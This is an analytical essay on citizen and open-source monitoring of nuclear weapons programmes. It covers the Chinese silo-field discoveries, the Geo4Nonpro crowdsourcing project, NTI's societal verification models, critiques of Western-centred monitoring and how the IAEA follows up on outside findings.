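| Field | Who found it | Silos, by early estimates | Made public in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen, Gansu | Decker Eveleth, with CNS | About 120 | 30 June |
| Hami, Xinjiang | Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen, FAS | About 110 | 26 July |
| Ordos, Inner Mongolia | Roderick Lee, China Aerospace Studies Institute | About 40 | 12 August |

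The Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* gives the dates, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *China's nuclear missile silo expansion* (2021) gives the estimate for Ordos. Korda and Kristensen used commercial satellite images. Lee used free Sentinel-2 images, in which each shelter would have been only about seven pixels wide. He was hardly an outside analyst, since his employer belongs to the US Air Force.

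The sequence is good evidence for working in the open, because analysts could use each other's findings without needing permission. FAS had described the silos at Jilantai, which helped Eveleth recognise the ones at Yumen. Less than a month after his discovery became public, FAS announced the field at Hami.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) later examined sharper images of all three fields. By then China had neither confirmed nor denied that it was building silos, according to FAS's *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo Construction*. US Strategic Command, which is in charge of America's nuclear forces, said that it was. When *The New York Times* reported the discovery at Hami, the command tweeted, "The public has discovered what we have been saying all along" (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. warns China is building more nuclear missile silos*, 2021).

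The command's earlier statements had been much less specific. Its chief, Admiral Charles Richard, had predicted that China's stockpile would double within a decade, and perhaps triple or quadruple (The War Zone's *China Increasing Its Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silos By A Factor Of Ten*). His prediction included no locations. The command did not say in its tweet that it already knew about either field, though it probably did, since American spy satellites exist to find construction on this scale. In August Richard suggested that people who enjoyed looking at satellite images of China should "keep looking", adding, "I usually have to pay someone to do that" (The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking*). This sounded like a hint that there was more to find.

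So the analysts may not have discovered anything that the US government did not already know, which weakens the claim that they can uncover a secret before an agency does. But they did find the fields independently, using images that other people could buy or download. Publishing the locations was also useful. The War Zone reports that the discoveries seem to have changed the minds of some people who had suspected the Pentagon of exaggerating China's plans.

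Because the silos' locations were public, analysts could also question Strategic Command's later claim that China had more intercontinental missile launchers than the United States. FAS checked images of every silo in the three fields and asked at what stage of construction the command had started counting them. Most of the silos at Hami might have been complete by October 2022, but many at Yumen were still under construction, and none at Ordos was finished (Federation of American Scientists' *STRATCOM Says China Has More ICBM Launchers Than The United States*). FAS also said that satellite images cannot show whether a silo contains a missile, so it could not determine how many were in use.

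### Geo4Nonpro tests the crowd

CNS had already tried to organise this kind of cooperation. In 2016 Hanham, Lewis and their colleague Catherine Dill launched Geo4Nonpro, a website where people could label features on satellite images of suspected weapons sites. *Announcing Geo4Nonpro!* (Hanham, 2016) described a planned "curated" crowd of experts, including rocket scientists, architects and hydrologists as well as the usual policy specialists. Others could apply to join. A separate CNS team would analyse the same images to see whether the crowd did better than the staff.

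CNS invited 526 experts, and 237 people joined. For each site, CNS uploaded images from different dates, sometimes with infrared or radar data. Users could switch between them and drop a pin with a short note on anything they recognised. *Geo4Nonpro 2.0* (Hanham, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) describes the results site by site but does not score the crowd against the staff.

The crowd was good at recognising visible objects. At a Chinese missile-testing complex near Korla, users picked out the launch pad, possible radar trucks and a route cleared of snow. One user thought some roadside signs were political slogans, which CNS found plausible for the region. At Shahrud in Iran, a user new to the website quickly noticed a fresh scorch mark where engineers may have tested a rocket motor. This was probably the crowd's most useful contribution, although CNS had cropped the image tightly around the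 place where an earlier mark had appeared, and the new user may not have been an amateur.

One user self-identified as a high-school junior, usually aged 16 or 17 in the United States. This user placed nearly 30 pins around a bombed research centre in Syria and cited other sources for some of them. This was the largest contribution at that site, but the building had already been in the news for weeks, and CNS does not credit the pins with any discovery.

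Geo4Nonpro's most important finding came from its staff. In May 2018, *The Washington Post* reported a secret uranium-enrichment site in North Korea, giving a slightly wrong name and no location. CNS researchers found a building at Kangson that fitted the report, and one of the journalist Ankit Panda's intelligence sources confirmed it. Again, the finding made public something that officials already knew. Geo4Nonpro users then labelled the security entrance, the monuments and the housing. So many people visited the page that nobody could add a pin for a couple of days.

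Most other sites got little attention. A North Korean missile factory attracted only a handful of pins, and when the 2018 report came out, no independent expert had yet labelled the radar image of North Korea's nuclear test site. Interest mostly followed the news. CNS also found that small images helped users find the important feature quickly but gave them less to explore. However, cropping an image well requires knowing roughly where that feature is, which is often the hardest part.

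With so few pins, Geo4Nonpro never really tested whether a large number of amateurs can match an expert. There is some evidence from easier tasks. IIASA, a research institute in Austria, compared 53,000 judgments about land cover in satellite images. Experts were right 69 per cent of the time and volunteers 62 per cent, though volunteers did as well or better on some tasks. Suppose five volunteers each answer a yes-or-no question, with a 62 per cent chance of being right. If they judge independently, the chance that the majority is right is

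$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.62^{k}\,0.38^{5-k}\approx 0.72$$

This is slightly better than one expert. But Geo4Nonpro showed users everyone else's pins as soon as they opened a page, so their judgments were not independent. Five people who repeat the first person's mistake are no better than one. Amateurs would also probably do worse at identifying rocket test stands than they did with fields and forests for IIASA, because test stands are much less familiar.

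### Bryan Lee's objection

Bryan Lee, who directed another programme at CNS, had expected something like this result. His 2013 essay in WMD Junction describes an online search for two climbers missing in the Andes. Volunteers organised themselves in less than 48 hours, and their work on satellite images led rescuers to within 1,000 feet of the bodies. Lee doubted that arms control could repeat this. He argued that social media are full of false information and that it is hard to keep millions of people interested in a technical subject. He added that governments can trace people who report something, and that supporters of nuclear weapons can organise online too.

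Lee still thought the tools could help experts, who could use social media to share early warnings and work together. He therefore wanted to replace "inspection by the people" with help from "select people". He thought experts would gain more from these tools than amateurs would.

Geo4Nonpro mostly supports him. CNS had chosen most of the project's members, and even so, the staff made the main discovery. One of the project's more productive partnerships was with Kristensen, who had been watching a Russian weapons store in Kaliningrad for more than a decade and pointed out three more storage sites nearby. The project ended in 2020, although *Geo4Nonpro Project* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2020) says CNS hoped to host the website again.

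Eveleth is harder to classify. Shephard Media called him an amateur, while his own post describes him as a former CNS fellow who was about to return as a student. He had no access to secret intelligence, but he had spent a long time studying China's missile bases. His discovery fits Lee's argument well if "expert" means someone with that kind of practice, but not if it means someone with a senior position.

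## The view that public information should serve official verification

Five years before CNS tried to organise a crowd of analysts, Rose Gottemoeller (2011) asked in a Stanford lecture, *From the Manhattan Project to the Cloud*, whether social networks and other public sources could help governments check treaties. She headed the State Department's arms control bureau and had recently negotiated New START with Russia. She called the lecture "an ideas speech", not policy, and gave versions of it in the United States and Europe over the next year.

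Earlier treaties had mostly limited missiles and bombers, which satellites could count. President Obama wanted the next one to cover warheads in storage too. Satellites were expensive, and Gottemoeller hoped governments could use unusual patterns in public data to decide where to point them. In a 2012 speech, *New Partnerships for Combating the Threat of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, she credited Rotblat with the idea of involving whole communities and repeated his argument that technical checks might not be enough in a disarmed world. She wanted public information to add to what officials already had, and officials would still have to confirm it. Unlike Rotblat, she did not propose a legal duty to report.

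### Balloons and tablets

Gottemoeller's boldest suggestion was a "public verification challenge". A government that wanted to prove it had no extra missiles in the woods would invite its own citizens to look for them, under international supervision. Her model was a 2009 contest in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tethered ten red weather balloons around the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. A team from MIT won in under nine hours. It promised $2,000 to whoever found a balloon, $1,000 to the person who had recruited the finder, $500 to that person's recruiter, and so on. However long the chain of recruiters, the payments for each balloon would total less than $4,000, so the team could not owe more than the $40,000 prize.

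Gottemoeller put the turnout at more than 4,300 teams and an estimated 2 million people. NTI, citing DARPA's final report, gives 4,367 registered individuals, 50 to 100 serious teams and about 350,000 people. Even the lower figure is impressive, but the balloons were in public parks, and nobody threatened the searchers. People who don't want to be found are harder to locate. In a 2012 contest, teams searched five cities for five volunteers posing as suspects, and the winners found only three. NTI also notes that a reward of up to $50 million produced no informant against Osama bin Laden in more than ten years.

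Gottemoeller also imagined using phones and tablets as sensors. Their accelerometers, which detect the device's orientation, can also pick up small tremors. If one tablet shakes, somebody has probably bumped the table, but if tablets across a region shake together, the cause may be an earthquake or a nuclear test. In *Mobilizing Ingenuity To Strengthen Global Security*, Gottemoeller (2013) accepted that official instruments would be needed to determine which. Google has used Android phones to detect earthquakes since 2020, which shows that the basic idea works. But phones would almost certainly have missed an event as small as the one near Lop Nur in June 2020, because test sites are remote and phones are mostly in towns.

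The State Department ran a contest in 2012 for ideas on how the public could support arms control verification and heard from more than 500 people. The runners-up proposed an app that would reward users for sharing information and an online game about verifying treaties. First prize went to Lovely Umayam, a graduate student in Monterey, for Bombshelltoe, a website about nuclear issues and culture. The website was a good way to interest people in the subject, but it didn't monitor nuclear activity.

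### What NTI meant by societal verification

Hinderstein and Hartigan (2012), both of NTI, took up the idea with examples such as the earthquake victims in Haiti who tweeted their locations to rescuers. Corey Hinderstein then chaired the working group behind NTI's July 2014 report. Six of the group's eleven members worked for US government departments or national laboratories, one of them as a contractor. Bryan Lee, who had doubted that amateurs could do much for arms control, was also a member.

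The group began with a hypothetical case in which a blogger posts a satellite image of a new building and specialists gather circumstantial evidence that it is suspicious. Meanwhile, officials study the same building using spy satellites, trade records and local news. NTI said governments were not ready for their private conclusion to differ from the public one.

Its definition therefore put states and international organisations in charge of using public information to verify a particular treaty. They would follow tested procedures that did not depend on a lucky find, whistleblowers or "amateur spies". Outside experts could still publish their own assessments and so make governments answer for theirs.

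NTI considered several other names for this. It rejected Melman's "inspection by the people" because that scheme depended almost entirely on whistleblowing and predated the mass of data people now produce without meaning to inform on anyone. "Public technical means" sounded too much like a set of sensors, and NTI also objected to "public" because private companies control most of the data and can cut off access for any reason. This objection was a good one, since Twitter ended free access for software developers in 2023 and Planet withheld its pictures of the Middle East in 2026. "Big data" and "social media analytics" described the material and tools but left out who would use them and how.

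### Four models

NTI distinguished between observing (collecting what people already publish) and mobilising (asking them for something new). A state can do either on its own or with the agreement of the country it is monitoring.

| Model | NTI's example | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| National observation | Noticing that key technical experts publish less or gather in unexpected places | Reliable methods; no consent needed |
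| National mobilisation | Asking people in another country to look for vehicles that move nuclear weapons | Contact with that country's public |
| Cooperative observation | Detecting a nuclear test in routine environmental data | An agreed way to settle disputes |
| Cooperative mobilisation | A government asking its citizens to watch enrichment plants or new buildings at nuclear sites | A great deal of trust |

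National observation is the easiest to start, but its example shows how many false alarms officials would face. Suppose a country has 10,000 scientists with relevant skills, and 20 of them join a secret programme (the numbers are invented). Sixteen of the 20 stop publishing, but so do 5 per cent of the others, because they retire, fall ill or move into industry. The share of silent scientists who are in the programme is

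$$\frac{16}{16+499}\approx 0.03$$

An analyst would have to investigate about 32 people to find one of them. Several specialists from the same institute falling silent in the same month would be a much better clue.

The mobilisation models fit badly with NTI's own definition. Someone who reports the movements of a weapons convoy to a foreign government is in effect an amateur spy, and NTI admits that national mobilisation could put people at risk. Under cooperative mobilisation, it even wanted legal protection for "professional insiders" whose reports might count as whistleblowing. The long-term version of the plan thus includes informants like Rotblat's, although the plan was supposed to do without them.

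Cooperative mobilisation is the same idea as Gottemoeller's public challenge. NTI noted that governments that trust each other enough to allow it may not want such strict checks. Cooperative mobilisation is most useful to a government falsely accused of cheating. NTI thought that mobilising the public in China might be unrealistic and could damage relations between governments, though Chinese experts might be willing to help check the data.

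### What the laboratories tested

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, did much of the early research. In *Use of Social Media to Target Information-Driven Arms Control and Nonproliferation Verification* (2012), Kreyling, Williams and colleagues gave examples of social-media "signatures", patterns in posts that might point to something relevant to a treaty. *Identifying, Visualizing, and Fusing Social Media Data* (2013) reported preliminary work with proxy events, which stand in for the violations that researchers can't stage.

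In *Examining the Role and Research Challenges of Social Media* (2014), Henry, Cramer and colleagues described case studies on undeclared facilities, unexplained events recorded by test-ban sensors, and the worldwide reaction to an Indian missile launch. They concluded that social media could add to existing analysis but would never replace traditional verification. NTI describes a study of Indian missile tests in which the search terms had double meanings, so the researchers also collected many posts about cricket. They spotted the mistake quickly once they had charted the posts by theme, but an analyst working in an unfamiliar language might not have.

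The volume of tweets was another limit. By NTI's figures, people were sending 6,845 tweets a second, or about 590 million a day, while the best analytical systems could use around a million. Filtering by keyword made the task manageable but could discard the one relevant post.

None of this research showed whether a given country's public was able to help. *The Global Diffusion of Societal Verification Tools* (Sayre, Kreyling and West, 2015) proposed measuring this with an index of countries, on the premise that a government inviting its citizens to take part needs a population both willing and able to do so. The paper presented a possible framework for the index and a plan for the research needed to build it, but did not rank countries. Such an index would be hard to interpret. Smartphones and internet connections are easy to count, but in a police state almost everyone may own a phone and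 nobody may dare to use it for verification.

A State Department fund also paid for work on web-based analysis by Sandia National Laboratories and the data company Recorded Future, according to the Living Library, a website on innovation in governance. Zoe Gastelum, who had worked on the Pacific Northwest studies, later reviewed the field for Sandia. She concluded in *Societal Verification for Nuclear Nonproliferation and Arms Control* that societal verification would supplement traditional methods, if it had any role at all.

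### Reprisals, false data and privacy

Contributors could go to prison. NTI cites a Russian treason law of 2012 that covers help to an international organisation "directed at harming Russia's security", and an American law that punishes some disclosures of defence information with up to ten years. NTI suggests that a treaty could require each country to protect people who report, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to pass criminal laws. A neutral clearing house could also remove names and locations from the data. But promises of anonymity have failed before. Haystack, a program meant to help Iranians avoid censorship after the 2009 election, turned out to let others identify its users.

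NTI also thought the protection would have to exclude anyone who disclosed classified information, because governments would not accept it otherwise. This is realistic, but it would leave out most of the people who know about a secret weapons programme, such as an engineer who knows what a lorry is carrying. The scheme could still protect outside observers, such as a villager who photographs the lorry.

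Gottemoeller worried about false data and wanted to be sure that governments could not "spoof" (fake the results of) their own public challenges. NTI was less worried because it thought analysts could readily detect all but extremely sophisticated manipulation, but a government hiding a bomb programme has a strong motive to use sophisticated methods. The Stanley Center (2019) pointed out that refuting a falsehood takes more time and money than spreading one, and that automated accounts can multiply the effect. According to Inkstick's *Arms Control in Today's Disinformation Environment, Part III*, both the parties to an agreement and outsiders who want it to fail can run disinformation campaigns.

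The best protection against faked public data is to use it only as a reason to check other sources. A faked photograph of a missile can waste a satellite pass, but it can't put a missile in the satellite's image. This works less well when the false posts are meant to hide something, because many invented sightings can make a real one hard to find. Analysts can also make honest mistakes in reading public data. NTI cites as a warning a study that drew on Chinese social media and concluded that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear weapons. In 2020 the Pentagon estimated the number of warheads to be in the low 200s.

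National observation raises the clearest privacy problem, because watching where scientists publish and meet is surveillance, even if every source is public. NTI recommended obeying each country's privacy laws and masking identities, but admitted that a search engine can often reveal them. It also suggested imagining how *The Washington Post* would report the project. DARPA had already faced such a backlash in the early 2000s, when Congress closed the office behind its Total Information Awareness programme after a public outcry.

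NTI was somewhat reassured by a poll in which 62 per cent of Americans ranked investigating terrorism above personal privacy. The poll is weak evidence about attitudes to treaty monitoring, where many of the people observed would be foreign scientists not suspected of terrorism.

### Does detection matter if nobody responds?

The Daily Signal, a conservative American news site, replied to one of Gottemoeller's speeches that the political response to cheating is what ultimately matters, and that the State Department had responded poorly in the cases of North Korea, Iran and Russia. Its claim that Russia had broken every arms control treaty it had signed with the United States was too sweeping, but the general point is sound. NTI itself says that a treaty does not deter cheating if states can violate it with impunity.

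Suppose that cheating brings a government a gain $G$, that other states detect it with probability $d$, and that they respond to a detected violation with probability $r$, at a cost $C$ to the cheat. A government that weighs only these things will comply if

$$d\,r\,C > G$$

If the penalty is ten times the gain from cheating, the detection rate multiplied by the response rate ($d \times r$) has to exceed 0.1 to deter it. When states respond to only one detected violation in 20, even perfect detection gives 0.05, and a state still gains by cheating. When they respond to half, a detection rate just above 20 per cent is enough. Adding sensors therefore won't deter cheating unless states have the political will to respond to more than one detected violation in ten.

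Supporters of societal verification can answer that $r$ is not fixed. A government can ignore a finding in a classified report more easily than one that voters and allies have seen. Early detection also gives states more options, and the American standard of "effective verification" that Gottemoeller quoted requires detecting a violation in time to respond. North Korea is the hard case for this reply. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and its first nuclear test in 2006. By then other governments had evidence, but they had no workable response that they were willing to carry out.

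### What became of the recommendations

NTI wanted governments to name a lead agency for societal data, write rules on ethics and privacy, test cooperative measures with allies, and begin talks on how future treaties should treat such data. There is no public sign that the United States did any of this as part of a societal verification programme. The future treaties did not materialise either. The 2017 ban treaty has no provision for citizens' reports, and New START, which already let each side use open sources, has expired.

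NTI's research recommendations did better. The US nuclear security agency paid for Sandia's *Considerations for the Development and Implementation of Crowdsourcing* (2019), on the use of crowds in IAEA safeguards. NTI had also asked for software that could handle foreign languages and slang, and commercial AI companies have since supplied much of it for reasons unrelated to arms control.

NTI's call for regular channels between officials and outside experts produced less. A professional society of nuclear-materials specialists has a working group on open-source information where the two can meet, but it has no role in compliance decisions.

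Some thinking about verification has since moved away from treaties. In her Stanford lecture, Gottemoeller had singled out Tamara Patton, a student in Monterey who built 3D models of a Pakistani plutonium complex from free satellite images. Patton later helped propose the Rotblat clause for the ban treaty. In *Verification Without a Treaty*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Patton and Podvig (2025) discuss what they call "demonstrative verification". This method does not need a treaty, so with no American–Russian treaty on strategic arms in force, it is easier to start than anything in NTI's cooperative models.

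## The view that independent monitoring extends the reach of powerful states

NTI wanted governments to learn to use what outsiders find. Sara Al-Sayed, a researcher at Princeton, objects that powerful governments already do. In *Revisiting Societal Verification for Nuclear Non-proliferation and Arms Control* (2022), Al-Sayed argued that states have co-opted some of the best-known monitoring work "in the service of US and Western hegemonic interests", and that this work does little to reduce nuclear danger.

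She does not oppose citizens checking on states. Her research at Princeton is partly about how people could report violations securely, and in 2023 she organised a workshop with Alexander Glaser and Zia Mian on what Rotblat's idea could mean today. The three organisers then wrote *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*, which presents their own view rather than a consensus of the participants.

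### How the argument runs

Most outside analysts work in the United States or Western Europe. Amy Zegart, a Stanford political scientist who admires their work, wrote in Defense One's *Today, Everyone's a Nuclear Spy* (2019) that connectivity was making everyone a potential intelligence officer. But the teams she credited with the breakthroughs, at Stanford, CNS and the Institute, were all American. The United Nations trains people in developing countries to use satellite images, but only for economic and social development, as security monitoring is outside the training office's mandate.

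The critics also say that these analysts mostly look where their governments are already looking. Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian call this a "selective gaze", in which some countries get constant scrutiny and others hardly any, depending on what worries leaders in Washington and allied capitals. They took the phrase from Rothe and Shim's *Sensing the ground* (2018), which is about human rights and environmental groups, not nuclear analysts. Rothe and Shim argue that these groups' use of satellite images reinforces the way states see the world, though it is often said to challenge that view.

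Independent monitoring could extend the reach of powerful states even if no official tipped off an analyst and no funder steered one. Al-Sayed (2024), in *Citizen Monitoring and the Entrenchment of the Nuclear Order*, points out that a group with little money often has to buy old images from a company's archive. The archive is fullest for places where big customers such as the US government have ordered images before. An analyst who needs a cheap series of images will therefore find more for a site that already worried the US government. Planet's daily but lower-resolution images have weakened this effect.

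Political talk can also influence what independent monitors look for. Müller (2023) recounts in *Satellites and the Changing Politics of Transparency in World Politics* that Lewis asked Eveleth to look for Chinese silos because of a rumour in Washington that China was greatly expanding its missile force.

The critics' other main term is the "clandestineness narrative", from Christopher Lawrence's 2020 article *Heralds of Global Transparency*. This is the assumption that states hide things because they are guilty, so secrecy is a sign of threat and openness a sign of innocence. Satellite companies have a commercial interest in this narrative. Benito's *How Analysts Uncover Covert Nuclear Facilities with Planet Data*, on Planet's website, presents Lewis's work as a way of studying what others deliberately hide.

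The Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz shows why people make the assumption and why it is wrong. In December 2002 the Institute published satellite images of the plant under construction, while the IAEA was still arranging to inspect it. Under the rules Iran then followed, it did not have to give the IAEA the design of a new plant until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so an unannounced building site was not in itself a violation, though many people treated it as one. Their suspicion was justified, because Iran later admitted that it had violated the rules by testing centrifuges with undeclared uranium at a workshop in Tehran, but the images of Natanz could not have proved this.

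Governments also judge some states' secrecy more harshly than others'. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the country to the UN Security Council, as it did Iran in 2006. The cases were not equal, because South Korea had come forward itself and the quantity was tiny. Still, Iran would probably not have received the same treatment for the same experiment.

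Publishing a finding leads to calls for an investigation, and the answers tend to raise further questions. A satellite image from 9 June 2025, four days before Israel began bombing Iran, shows a truck carrying 18 large sealed barrels at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan. Some analysts thought the barrels might contain highly enriched uranium, while others suspected that Iran wanted the satellite to see them (Balluffier, 2026, *Satellite Image Shows Mysterious Cargo at Iranian Nuclear Site in 2025*). The search for activity continued after the bombing, although CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity in Iran* reports almost none at the three sites that American aircraft had hit.

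Al-Sayed explains this cycle with the political theorist Langdon Winner's idea that people often adjust their goals to suit their tools. People want security, and monitoring provides transparency as the way to get it. Transparency then reveals new dangers, which become a reason for more monitoring. She is right that this can go on indefinitely, but so can medical screening, which finds more illness the more people doctors test. Whether the cycle is harmful depends on how many of the dangers are real and on what governments do about them.

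### Whose government?

Rotblat intended citizens to report their *own* state. Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian think a community faithful to his idea would hold its own governments to account under international law banning nuclear weapons. They say monitoring without that purpose may spread distrust and even be destabilising.

Lawsuits and lobbying work only on an analyst's own government. An American's finding about Iran therefore influences Iran mostly through pressure from other governments, and the strongest governments can apply the most pressure.

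Many independent analysts call their work open-source intelligence, or OSINT, which is also the term intelligence agencies use. A reader in Tehran could understandably mistake the analysts' work for that of the agencies. *Public Open Source Analysis and Intelligence* (Ashdown, 2022) examines the ethical problems of using one term for such different activities.

Rotblat's own scheme also had this problem. The Security Council's five permanent members, all nuclear-armed, could veto the sanctions he relied on. If nobody inside a police state can safely speak, limiting citizens to monitoring their own governments would leave the most repressive states with the least scrutiny.

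### Does anyone have a count?

Rothe and Shim sorted the satellite projects that Amnesty International and the American Association for the Advancement of Science had listed online by region, subject and source of images. They say that in the examples they discuss, all the monitored states are in the global South and the organisations monitoring them are in the North. They acknowledge that such sorting involves subjective decisions. "All" also seems too strong, because they cite a study of the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia in South Ossetia.

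Nobody seems to have published a similar count for nuclear sites, and the partial evidence is mixed. Three of the five volumes of the *Nuclear Weapons Databook* were about the United States, and the *Nuclear Notebook* covers all nine nuclear-armed states. But these are inventories of arsenals, and the critics mainly object to the search for suspicious buildings, which clearly concentrates on Iran. *Seizing Nuclear Tehran* (2022) calls Iran's nuclear behaviour one of the most intensively examined topics in security studies, and compares the debate to Cold War Kremlinology because it is so politicised and prone to self-censorship. Two Stanford students who did a class project on satellite images and nuclear weapons also ended up studying Natanz, according to CISAC's *A class project shines new light on an Iranian nuclear facility*.

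A simple count of findings would be misleading anyway. Suppose two countries each have 100 unexplained buildings, and two in each country hide nuclear work. Analysts check 90 buildings in the first country and ten in the second. They recognise all those that hide nuclear work, but also wrongly suspect one in 20 of the others they check.

| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings checked | 90 | 10 |
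| Hidden plants found, on average | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| False alarms, on average | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| Reports per building checked | 0.07 | 0.07 |

If analysts spend 90 per cent of their effort on one of two identical countries, they will produce nine times as many reports about it. If they then use past reports to decide where to look next, they will again spend 90 per cent of their effort on that country, and the record will seem to justify their original choice, whatever it was.

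The last row would reveal the mistake only if analysts published how many places they had checked, including those where they found nothing. Rodgers and Bermudez did this for one tunnel area at Lop Nur. Analysts publish such reports less often than they publish discoveries, probably because few newspaper editors want them.

An uneven count would not by itself prove bias. Iran promised under the NPT not to make nuclear weapons, so a secret enrichment plant there may break the treaty, while a new American warhead factory is legal under most readings of it. Critics can answer that the NPT also obliges the United States to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith, and that few analysts look for violations of that obligation. Both points seem to me to describe the treaty correctly, but a satellite can help check Iran's promise much more than the American one.

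### Cases that fit and cases that don't

In May 2025 CNS researchers used a video clip and satellite images to locate four air-defence radars around Natanz, and Breaking Defense published the results in *Iran's air defenses around nuclear site more brittle than expected* (2025). Israel bombed Natanz the next month. Israel surely had better information, so the article probably made no difference to the attack. But radar positions don't show whether Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. This was military analysis of an adversary's defences, and it fits the critics' description very well.

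The discovery of China's missile silos partly supports this view. Müller points out that the discoveries backed the US government's claims without requiring it to publish its own satellite images. In March 2022 the head of Strategic Command told Congress that commercial images had revealed three new missile fields, and presented this as vindication of his earlier warnings. CNS and FAS had argued for arms control and suggested that China might be building silos because it feared its missiles would not survive an American attack, but they could not control how others used their work. China kept building, and American officials gained an argument for modernising their own arsenal. The silos did not cause that modernisation, however, because it had begun years earlier.

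Other cases fit this view badly. In the 1980s Greenpeace identified American ships that carried nuclear weapons into foreign ports, which embarrassed Washington and its allies. Al-Sayed includes this campaign among the forerunners of today's work, but thinks the analysts' politics have changed since then. But there are more recent examples. In 2019 CNS researchers identified a probable missile factory in Saudi Arabia, a close American partner. In 2023 Lewis supplied CNN with satellite images of new construction at the Russian, Chinese and American nuclear test sites. During the 2026 war, journalists used commercial images to show that the United States had probably bombed a school.

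Israel, an American partner, is the most revealing case. In 2020 US regulators relaxed the resolution limit on American companies' satellite images of Israel from 2 metres to 0.4, but Al-Sayed says that companies still tend to censor their images of the country. In February 2021 the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group with close links to Princeton, published images of major new construction at Dimona. The press reported it, but no international investigation followed. Israel has not joined the NPT, so the IAEA had no general right to inspect the site.

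### What practitioners reply

Many analysts would say that their work calms fears as often as it raises them. In February 2015, during the nuclear talks with Iran, an exiled opposition group claimed to have found a secret centrifuge plant under a site in Tehran. The group had drawn attention to Natanz in 2002, so its claim was hard to dismiss. The site belonged to Matiran, a company that makes identity documents. Lewis writes in *Commercial Satellite Imagery* that his team investigated with satellite images and concluded that a centrifuge plant there was unlikely. Pike's pictures of the North Korean launch site had a similar purpose. Withorne, in *Using emerging technology for escalation management*, adds that public information can help people "fact check" nuclear threats, which might keep a bluff from turning into a crisis.

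These examples refute the claim that monitoring only feeds suspicion. They are a weaker answer to the objection that monitors examine some states more than others, because analysts who clear Iran of a false charge are still examining Iran. The exiles chose the target, and the analysts spent their time responding to the exiles' claims.

Practitioners also reply that hidden programmes are the actual problem. Iraq hid one before 1991, and Syria disguised a reactor. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *Too much information, too little IAEA* argues that the IAEA cannot monitor everything, and the agency expects nuclear power to grow, which will give inspectors more to watch. The practitioners' reply is strong against anyone who thinks secrecy should never count as evidence, because a state that disguises a building gives others some reason to worry. How much depends on how often innocent states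 do the same, and they often do, because a government that fears an air raid will also bury or disguise legal facilities. The bombing of Iran has probably made secrecy a weaker sign of guilt.

Practitioners' preferred remedy is more analysts in more countries. Technology is no longer the main obstacle. Igor Moric calculated in 2022 that 265 commercial satellites, working together, could photograph the territory of the nuclear-weapon states about every eight hours at a resolution of 5 metres. Someone in Brazil could in principle watch American missile fields as closely as someone in California watches Chinese ones. Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian suggest a regional conference that builds on Brazil's experience with satellites and its membership of Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone. They would also involve people living near uranium mines, weapons plants and waste sites, who have their own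 reasons to watch their governments.

Progress has been modest. Open Nuclear Network, whose paper *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation* considers how non-governmental groups can counter false claims, is based in Vienna, which is outside the United States but still in Europe. *The rise of open source intelligence* concludes that the growth of public data is not democratising intelligence. Newcomers also need training, and if established American centres provide it, they may pass on their choice of targets along with their methods.

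Having more analysts and publishing lists of the places they had checked would probably make the coverage fairer, but neither would have led to an inspection at Dimona. The criticism is therefore strongest when it concerns what happens after publication. Outside analysts do sometimes examine the United States and its partners, but no inspectorate or Security Council majority will act on what they find there. A finding about Iran can lead to inspections, sanctions or an air raid, so an analyst who publishes one has more reason to worry about being wrong.

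## Do inspectors and governments act on outside findings?

The IAEA does not have to reply to an analyst who publishes a picture of a suspicious building. The agency can read the finding, but it needs a legal basis for each step it takes afterwards. That basis gets weaker the further the building is from anything the state has declared.

### From a public image to the Board of Governors

Information analysts in the IAEA's safeguards department collect news reports, scientific papers, trade data and satellite images. The agency's statute does not bar them from reading blogs, and Article VIII encourages member states to pass on whatever they think would help. According to an IAEA video summarised in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and carried out nearly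 3,000 verifications in the field in 2025. That averages about 15 images for each of the 191 states with safeguards agreements, though the agency surely buys far more of some states, such as Iran, than of others.

The IAEA's own staff interpret commercial satellite images. Outside analysis is a separate input, and the agency does not seem to publish how much it receives or how much is useful. Its February report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), repeatedly mentions commercial images but credits no research centre. An analyst whose work did help would probably never find out, because the agency has to keep most safeguards information confidential.

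Next, in the state evaluation, staff compare the information with the state's declarations and the inspectors' results. They can do this because the standard safeguards agreement covers all of a state's nuclear material in peaceful use, whether the state has declared it or not. A finding is most useful here if it contradicts a declaration. Sometimes the contradictory information comes from the state itself. In June 2023 Iran's atomic energy organisation announced on its website that it had chosen sites for new reactors, but Iran had not given the IAEA the early design information that the agency says Iran must provide.

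The agency then asks the state for an explanation. Under the Additional Protocol, it must give the state a chance to respond before drawing any conclusion, and normally before requesting access. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the protocol lets inspectors visit the location at 24 hours' notice and take samples. A state without the protocol has to admit inspectors to declared facilities. To go anywhere else, the agency would need a "special inspection", which it has demanded from an unwilling state only once, in North Korea in 1993. North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the NPT.

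If the matter remains unresolved, the Director General reports to the Board of Governors, which can find the state in non-compliance and refer it to the UN Security Council. Commercial images led the IAEA to ask to inspect the Isfahan tunnels on 6 February 2026, and Iran refused the same day. The Director General reported the refusal to the Board and the Security Council on 27 February, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran the next morning. The request had a firm legal basis because the tunnels belonged to declared facilities, but it did not lead to an inspection.

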